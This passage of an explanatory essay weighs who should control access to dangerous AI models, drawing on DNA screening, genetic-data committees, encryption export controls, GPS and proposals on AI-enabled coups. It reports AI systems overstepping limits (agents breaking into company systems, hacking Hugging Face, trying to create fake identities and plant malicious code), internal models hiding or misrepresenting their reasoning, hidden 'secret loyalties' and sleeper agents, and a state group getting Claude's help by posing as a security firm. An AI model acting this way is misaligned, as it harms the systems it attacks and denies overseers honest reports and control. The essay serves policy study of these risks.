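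Screening has relied heavily on suppliers' voluntary cooperation. In 2024 the White House told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024.

The checks can also fail. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Microsoft researchers later found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing, and offered the riskiest data only to vetted readers through a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS. Officials had failed to set up a similar channel for the flu papers.

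Screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks, because an attacker can keep trying suppliers until one accepts the order. Restrictions on AI have the same weakness as long as some developers publish capable models. Governments could require every DNA supplier in their territory to screen orders, and customs officers can stop a parcel. AI is harder to contain because a model's weights can cross a border in hours.

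### Committees for human genetic data

Data access committees are the closest existing model for a panel that would rule on individual requests to use an AI system. They decide which researchers may study genetic and health data that could reveal private facts about the people it came from.

A researcher who wants data from dbGaP, the NIH's main genetic database, describes a project and gets a senior official at their institution to sign the request. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* explains that one or more committees then review it. They check who the applicant is and whether the project fits the consent that participants gave. Someone who donated DNA for diabetes research, for example, may not have agreed to a study of intelligence. The committees therefore control both who gets the data and what they use it for.

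An undated NIH summary lists 30,374 requests since 2007, of which committees had approved 20,272 (67%). The summary doesn't break down the rest into refused, pending and withdrawn requests. By July 2018 approvals had reached 42,292, and NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations, about 0.1% of approvals. That count includes only the violations NIH identified, so the true number may be higher.

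Committees that control access to genomic and related health data vary widely in how long they take to decide on requests. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 35 committee members around the world for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024). About 42% said their committee usually decided within a week, but 27% said it took at least four weeks. If committees' speeds are independent, a researcher who needs data from four of them would have a 72% chance of waiting at least four weeks for at least one.

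Applicants report longer waits because they also count the time they spend on the forms. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 30 of 80 dbGaP users said the whole process took less than three months the first time, and another 30 said it took three to four months. One researcher complained to NIH in a public consultation that some committees replied within three working days, while the National Cancer Institute's took two months. British committees that control dementia data took a median of 28 days to respond, according to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*.

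The committees also use different rules to reach decisions. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 41% of members said their committee decided by majority vote, 41% said it needed unanimity, and 15% said the chair decided. The decision rule can matter as much as the criteria, because a unanimity rule blocks many more good requests than a majority rule, as in the earlier example of five key holders.

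In the survey, 29% of committee members said disagreement over the meaning of data-sharing terms was a common cause of delay, while 71% cited incomplete applications. The researchers did not send the same request to several committees, so the survey can't show how often committees would reach opposite decisions.

Some organisations have given a panel the power to make binding refusals. *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER, the HDR-UK Data Hub* sets out the rules of a British committee that considers requests for hospital data. Its members apply to join, unlike those of a citizens' jury, who are chosen by lot. Experts advise the members but can't vote. If the members can't agree unanimously, 80% of them must support a request for it to pass. The organisation that holds the data must accept a refusal. The committee also publishes plain-language summaries of its work. An AI developer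 could adopt nearly all these rules for appeals.

Time would be the main obstacle. Committee work was not in the job description of 71% of the members surveyed, and 57% said their committee received fewer than ten requests a month. A programme with thousands of applicants would need paid reviewers or automatic approval of simple cases. Committees can save some work by relying on checks others have already made. The cancer data office described in *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* asks for a local ethics committee's approval where the applicant's country requires it, instead of repeating the ethics review.

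National security has begun to affect these decisions too. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled data. Location alone disqualifies these applicants, as Chinese ownership does under Anthropic's ban, so no committee considers the merits of their projects. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes changes to dbGaP's online system to comply with national security directives.

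### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government long treated encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export strong ones. The Commerce Department took over most of this licensing at the end of 1996. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so the rules restricted foreigners' access to encryption but not how people used it.

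For much of the 1990s companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, but not with much longer ones. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try.

The 40-bit limit on encryption keys was supposed to give foreign customers a weaker product, but it left them with almost no protection. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to break a 40-bit key used by Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second. It broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

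The export rules did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software also spread abroad, including PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 and that soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters then printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into software.

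The US government tried a compromise in 1993, a chip called Clipper that offered strong encryption but let police decrypt the communications it protected. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves. Control was split, but both agencies belonged to the same government, so the arrangement did little to reassure foreign buyers. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the police access, and few people bought the chip.

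Courts also began to treat source code as speech, though their rulings were less decisive than people often suggest. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but left a lower court to decide whether the rules were valid. In an earlier case, a judge had sided with the government when it let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not the same code on a disk.

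In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. American companies had been losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed secure connections.

The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which presumably made spying easier for some years. They also left both Americans and foreigners at risk. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on old export-grade keys, the weak version made for foreigners, and then break them.

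Chinese AI models now weaken US restrictions much as foreign encryption products did. The comparison is imperfect because a few skilled programmers can write encryption software on ordinary computers, while training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. The encryption court cases also offer AI developers limited help because they concerned source code, not model weights.

### Blurred signals from GPS satellites

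The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites send out timed signals. A receiver uses the signals' travel times to work out its distance from several satellites, then uses those distances to work out its position. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signals, so the Defense Department restricted their accuracy rather than who could receive them.

Under a policy called Selective Availability, which began in 1990, the public GPS signals contained deliberate errors. Military receivers had secret keys to remove them, but a civilian's position could be wrong by about 100 metres. Accuracy depended on whether users had a key, regardless of what they were doing, so a ferry captain and an enemy gunner got the same error.

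Engineers soon got around this with differential GPS, which uses a ground receiver whose exact location is known. If GPS places that receiver 60 metres east of its true position, a transmitter broadcasts the error, and a nearby ship with the same error moves its calculated position 60 metres west. (Real systems correct the distance to each satellite separately.) The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations that typically cut the error to less than 10 metres, so one part of the government was removing errors that another had added. The military had itself switched off the errors during the Gulf War of 1990–91, because it was short of military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones.

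President Clinton ended Selective Availability, which degraded civilian GPS everywhere, on May 1, 2000. By then the military had shown that it could block GPS in a particular region instead, and in 2007 the government announced that a new generation of satellites would not have the feature. Narrower controls remain, including encrypted signals for the armed forces and export rules on receivers that work at missile speeds.

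A filter on a public AI model similarly makes the model worse for everyone to hinder a few. A developer that still hosts the model can sometimes replace the filter with a more precise measure, such as closing an attacker's account, much as the military replaced the errors with regional blocking.

### When access control lasted

The table compares the five cases on three conditions that might help access control last: a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, few legitimate users, and slow copying.

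| Case | Who decided | What they restricted | Physical bottleneck | Legitimate users | Copying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Journals, with advice from a US board | Who could read the methods | None | Few | Instant | Full publication within months |
| Select agents | US health and agriculture agencies, with FBI checks | Users and some experiments | Live samples and laboratories | Thousands | Slow, needs skill | Still in force |
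| Human genetic data | Committees at research bodies | Users and their projects | None | Thousands | Fast | Still in force, with uneven delays |
| Encryption | US State and Commerce Departments | Foreign users | None | Millions | Fast | Mostly abandoned in 2000 |
| GPS accuracy | US president and Defense Department | Users without military keys | Satellites | Millions | Impossible for most, but corrections were cheap | Ended in 2000 |

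Select agents are the only case that meets all three conditions. Nuclear safeguards also depend on scarce material and on plants that are hard to hide. Encryption met none of the conditions. GPS had a strong bottleneck because few countries could launch rival satellites, but millions of people had a harmless use for better accuracy and a cheap way to get it.

Genetic data is the exception, because anyone who receives a file can copy it. The controls have lasted partly because a researcher who leaks data may lose future access and funding, and their university, which signed the request, can also punish them. Leaked data would also be of little use to most criminals. Neither safeguard would work well for a hacking model, which criminals want badly and could use without caring about a research career.

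Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and a restriction can last without doing much good. But the conditions help to sort AI systems. A frontier model that stays on its developer's servers has a bottleneck and is hard to copy. If the developer offers it only to a few hundred vetted organisations, it resembles a select agent. A version offered to the public has far too many legitimate users to vet individually. An open-weight model is closer to PGP. A model can also move from one group to another as rivals catch up.

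### Managed access to biological AI models

Specialised biological models fit these conditions better than chatbots do. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a protein folds or designing a vaccine, but some could help an attacker design a more dangerous virus. Few people need the riskiest models, and many who do already belong to institutions that can vouch for them.

Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, borrow ideas from the committees on genetic data and from the checks that DNA suppliers run on their customers. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk.

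| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

Above the lowest level, the requirements are one step looser when a tool is hosted, because the host can monitor requests and keep safeguards in place. A work email address may be enough to show that someone is a legitimate user. To confirm a user's reason for wanting access, the host might check an identity document and the applicant's publications. For a specific project, it could ask for proof of funding or call one of the applicant's colleagues. These checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers use for their riskiest orders,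 because a model produces designs, not physical DNA.

Managed access could shut out good scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour established institutions. Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person rather than a computer to review applications. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines for epidemics, plans to manage access to its own biological AI system using clear, objective criteria set in advance. These approaches conflict, because the discretion that lets a reviewer make an exception for an unknown laboratory also allows favouritism.

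*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme based on the customer checks that banks use against money laundering. Feldman and colleagues argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter can't identify which designs to block. If they are right, checking the user matters more in biology than in areas where harmful requests are easier to recognise.

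Another approach is to control the data that developers need to train a dangerous model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five levels. Nearly all of it would be at level 0 and stay open. Level 4 would include experimental data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The rules would apply to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Officials would lift them for any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. That exception addresses one of the main objections to restricting the flu papers, which was that health officials needed the information.

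Researchers would run their code on the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system, and reviewers would check the results before releasing them. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the system. Restricting this data would create a bottleneck, because producing more of it requires slow, expensive laboratory work.

Early experiments suggest that training data matters. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out many viral sequences, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting their sequences and at identifying coronavirus variants that evade immunity. A developer who leaves dangerous data out of an open model therefore gains little if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

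Bloomfield and colleagues base their levels on the assumption that a model needs experimental results to learn what makes a virus more dangerous, and they acknowledge that this may prove wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, restricting new laboratory data will not stop anyone from building them.

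## Misuse by many or power held by a few

Any rule that keeps a dangerous model from most people leaves it with a smaller group. Supporters of strict control think this makes everyone safer because fewer people can misuse the model. Critics worry about what the smaller group will do with it. This disagreement underlies all five answers to the question of who should decide.

### The two arguments

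The argument from misuse has four premises:

1. A capable model lets one person do harm that used to take a team of experts.
2. Among a very large number of users, a few will want to do such harm.
3. Nobody can reliably identify or stop all of them once they have the model.
4. Some of the harm can't be undone.

The risk of misuse is an argument for giving fewer people access to a powerful model. Suppose a billion people can use it, one in ten million of them wants to cause mass death, and each of these 100 people has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To get that below 1%, safeguards would have to cut each person's chance to about 0.01%.

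The argument from concentrated power also has four:

1. Rulers and executives depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's work and obey whoever controls it.
3. A small group with sole access to such AI could therefore get round elections, courts, strikes and competitors.
4. The group might then keep its power indefinitely.

Its conclusion is that no small group should have sole access. All eight premises could be true together, in which case every choice about access makes one of the dangers worse.

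### Evidence of misuse

In biology, the largest laboratory trial so far suggests that AI in 2025 gave beginners only limited help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

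Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further with most procedures. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

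This is fairly good evidence that those models did not make beginners several times more capable. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. But some attackers might be trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

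The models have improved since then. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on a virology test made by SecureBio, placing it at the very top of the range for human experts. As the trial demonstrated, a written test doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the work, but the 2025 result may no longer hold.

Hackers have already used AI in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by a group that it believed, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers got Claude's help by pretending to work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made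 things up, including passwords that did not work.

These hackers were professionals, so the campaign is weak evidence about what amateurs could do. Anthropic's ban on customers in China did not keep them out, but Anthropic could notice the attacks and close the accounts because it hosted the model. The group apparently worked for a government, so this was misuse by an already powerful actor.

Models became much better at hacking in 2026. In *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that Mythos Preview had the skills of an advanced security researcher. Unlike earlier models, it could write attacks as well as find flaws. Epoch AI's researchers built attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3, which showed that such skill is no longer confined to closed models.

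The evidence of misuse is therefore strongest for hacking, where people can usually repair the damage, and weakest for biology, where they often can't. Some of the evidence also comes from companies with a stake in who controls access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided some of the funding for the biology trial, although the trial's funders did not control its design.

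### How a few people could take power

A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working and the public has to give in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI that outperforms the best human experts could remove that need:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person.
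- The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to obey the law but are secretly loyal to that executive.
- A few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

A secret loyalty could spread from one AI model to the next. A chief executive might replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to hide a loyalty in the next model. That model would hide it in its successor, and eventually an army might buy a model that carries it. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. Testers would find a hidden loyalty especially hard to detect if the company that hid it had much better AI than they did.

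A small group might take power without a coup. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but the parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so nobody can strike, and the government gets its money from the AI industry instead of workers' taxes. Voters choose whoever promises the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

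One objection is that almost everyone, including most of today's elite, would lose from this, so they would join forces to stop it. Hadshar replies that AI may change things faster than institutions can react, that people may not notice what is happening, and that the group could buy off many who would otherwise resist. Another objection, from the comments on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the same danger, is that when Anthropic had a model that could break into banks, it gave the model to defenders through Glasswing. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had little hope of winning a conflict with the US government, so it did not face the temptation that Davidson and colleagues describe.

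No group has yet taken over a country with AI, and armies still depend on human soldiers. The argument rests on older evidence that people with enough power sometimes abuse it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some coups have needed only a few battalions.

Competition between developers offers some protection against the power of any one company, but less against a government that can choose among them. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the Defense Department's classified networks hours after the department cut its use of Claude.

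### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Independent auditors with access to the model and its training data would look for secret loyalties. Security inside the company would have to restrain senior executives as well as outsiders, for instance by requiring several people to approve the use of a model without safeguards. Armies would buy AI from several developers, and no single person would command enough military AI to take over.

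They would also share each dangerous capability with several parties, but not the same ones in every case:

- *Military research*: not shared widely, but overseen by several government bodies.
- *Hacking*: first for those who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring its use.
- *AI research*: for employees and auditors, so that executives can't hide changes to a model.
- *Political and strategic advice*: for the public where possible, and otherwise at least for employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

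These recommendations accept much of the argument from misuse. They would keep a weapons model from terrorists and also from a president acting alone. Their weakness is that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that a government can't change a supplier's contract by itself, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The Defense Department's fight with Anthropic shows how hard a government may push to change such a contract.

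### Models kept for company staff

The two arguments came into conflict at the leading developers in late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. One proposal was to keep the models inside the company and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

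OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

Withholding a model stops the public from misusing it, but employees still use it, often to build the next one. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Staff used it to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE. If a better model helps its developer improve faster than everyone else, the capability gap grows even when the delay before release stays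 the same. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead amounts to twice as much progress.

Outsiders know little about how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic described Model 2 as noticeably better at many internal tasks, but said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It admitted that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' abilities. By November, Mills's sources were calling the unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. The clearest public sign came that month, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

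Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. Open-weight models trail public closed models by about another four months on Epoch AI's index. By these rough estimates, someone who relies on open-weight models may be seven to 13 months behind a developer's own staff.

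Such a lead could matter much more once AI does most AI research. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic.

Kokotajlo once thought secrecy would help prevent a race, but he concluded that rivals were racing anyway. He now argues that secrecy would leave a few executives and officials to judge whether the most powerful AI was safe and to decide what to do with it. He proposes that developers keep the weights secret but publish their internal models' test scores and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access.

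This would let far more people look for faults, but would also reveal some information to criminals and rival states. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate that cost, because foreign spies will probably learn about the models anyway. A commenter on his essay raised the harder problem that publicity doesn't transfer power. The people who train the AI would still choose its goals, or the government would step in and choose them.

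### A personal AI for everyone

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026) considers a more radical way to spread power. It is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and distinguishes two ideas often called democratic AI. One is that a democratic government could control a single ASI, perhaps with citizens voting on what it should do, and the other is that many people could each have their own ASI.

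The author wants to protect individual freedom, which a majority can take away. A government that controlled the only ASI could impose the majority's wishes on everyone, whereas people with their own AI could each defend their interests. Even a citizens' panel that fairly represented the public could vote to restrict a minority.

Simply asking a developer to hand out an ASI would fail, because the developer could keep it. The essay therefore proposes a gradual process:

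1. Everyone gets a capable AI assistant that falls well short of superintelligence.
2. Developers improve it slightly, so that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Everyone gets the new version, and the process repeats.

A developer that kept the new version would face a conflict with the rest of the world, and whether it could win would depend on who has the chips as well as who has the model. Suppose one company has 30% of the world's computing power, and each copy of the old and new models needs the same amount to run. Even if everyone else worked together, the company could outmatch them once each new copy was worth more than about 2.3 old ones (70 ÷ 30). If the company had only 10%, each new copy would have to be worth more than nine old ones.

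The author gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working and would prefer an international treaty to pause frontier development. The plan would also need a treaty, to keep progress slow, with chip monitoring and a way to shut down data centres. It does nothing about misuse, since terrorists would get each new version too. A commenter suggested looking for dangerous uses before each step and waiting until countermeasures were ready, which would amount to a series of adaptation buffers.

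The essay raises two further objections to its own plan. AI systems with conflicting goals might threaten one another and cause great suffering. Animals such as factory-farmed chickens would not benefit, because nobody will give them their own AI systems.

### Comparing the dangers

The best number of holders depends on how likely each danger is. Suppose, using invented figures, that each holder of an unrestricted model has a 2% chance of trying to seize power, and every other holder independently has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. Each holder also has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, perhaps because someone steals the model.

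| Holders | Successful seizure of power | Catastrophic misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A second holder doesn't help in this example, because it might try to seize power too. Seven or eight holders are safest. But if each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, a single holder would be safest, with a total risk of 3%. The example also treats a permanent dictatorship and an attack as equally bad. Anyone who thinks the dictatorship would be much worse should accept more holders.

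Limiting who holds an unrestricted model does not have to limit who can use a filtered one, as Mythos and Fable show. A person can therefore worry about both misuse by many and power held by a few, and still support wide public access to most models.

| Who decides | A reader who mainly fears misuse | A reader who mainly fears concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Can accept this if vetting and security work well | Should want outside audits and public reports on internal models |
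| Governments | Should favour binding rules for every developer | Should oppose secret criteria and control by one official |
| Nobody (wide access) | Should oppose it where defences are poor | Should favour it for most models, along with wider access to chips |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Should want quick action first and review afterwards | Should value the panel's independence, but ask who enforces its decisions |
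| Several parties | Should want a strict rule for releasing weights | Should favour it if the parties are truly independent |

For the few models that could cause a catastrophe, split control best addresses both misuse by many and the abuse of power held by a few, because the same holders can block a reckless release and a leader's abuse. It is less useful for an ordinary chatbot, where the delays would do more harm than they prevented.

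New evidence could change these judgements. A larger version of the biology trial, with current models and some trained biologists, would be especially useful. If AI made participants several times more likely to succeed, the case for restricting models' biological abilities would be much stronger. Reliable vaccines and DNA screening would weaken that case, even if the models kept improving.

Regularly testing internal and public models on the same scale would show whether insiders' lead over the public was growing. If it was, or if armies began replacing soldiers with AI that obeyed a single commander, concentrated power would become a more urgent danger than misuse by many. A proven way to detect secret loyalties in AI systems would make it safer to leave control of them to a few.

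### Losing control of the AI itself

Both arguments assume that somebody controls the AI, but several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on that. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them involving Mythos 5. These included attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

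Rules about who may use a model would not have prevented these incidents, because no customer was misusing the model. Internal models may be especially risky, since staff give them access to the systems that build and test their successors. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers how a model in that position might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as "very low", but raised that rating to "low" after the recent incidents.

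Companies also make mistakes in supervising their models. In one case Anthropic disclosed in August, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Supervision may get harder because, according to the people Mills interviewed, some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it.

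A person who tried to seize power with AI could make this danger worse. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI with great power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could seize power from the plotter.

Wider access has mixed effects on the risk of people losing control of an AI model. More outside researchers could study the model and find faults that its developer missed. But every additional organisation that runs an unrestricted copy could also lose control of it.
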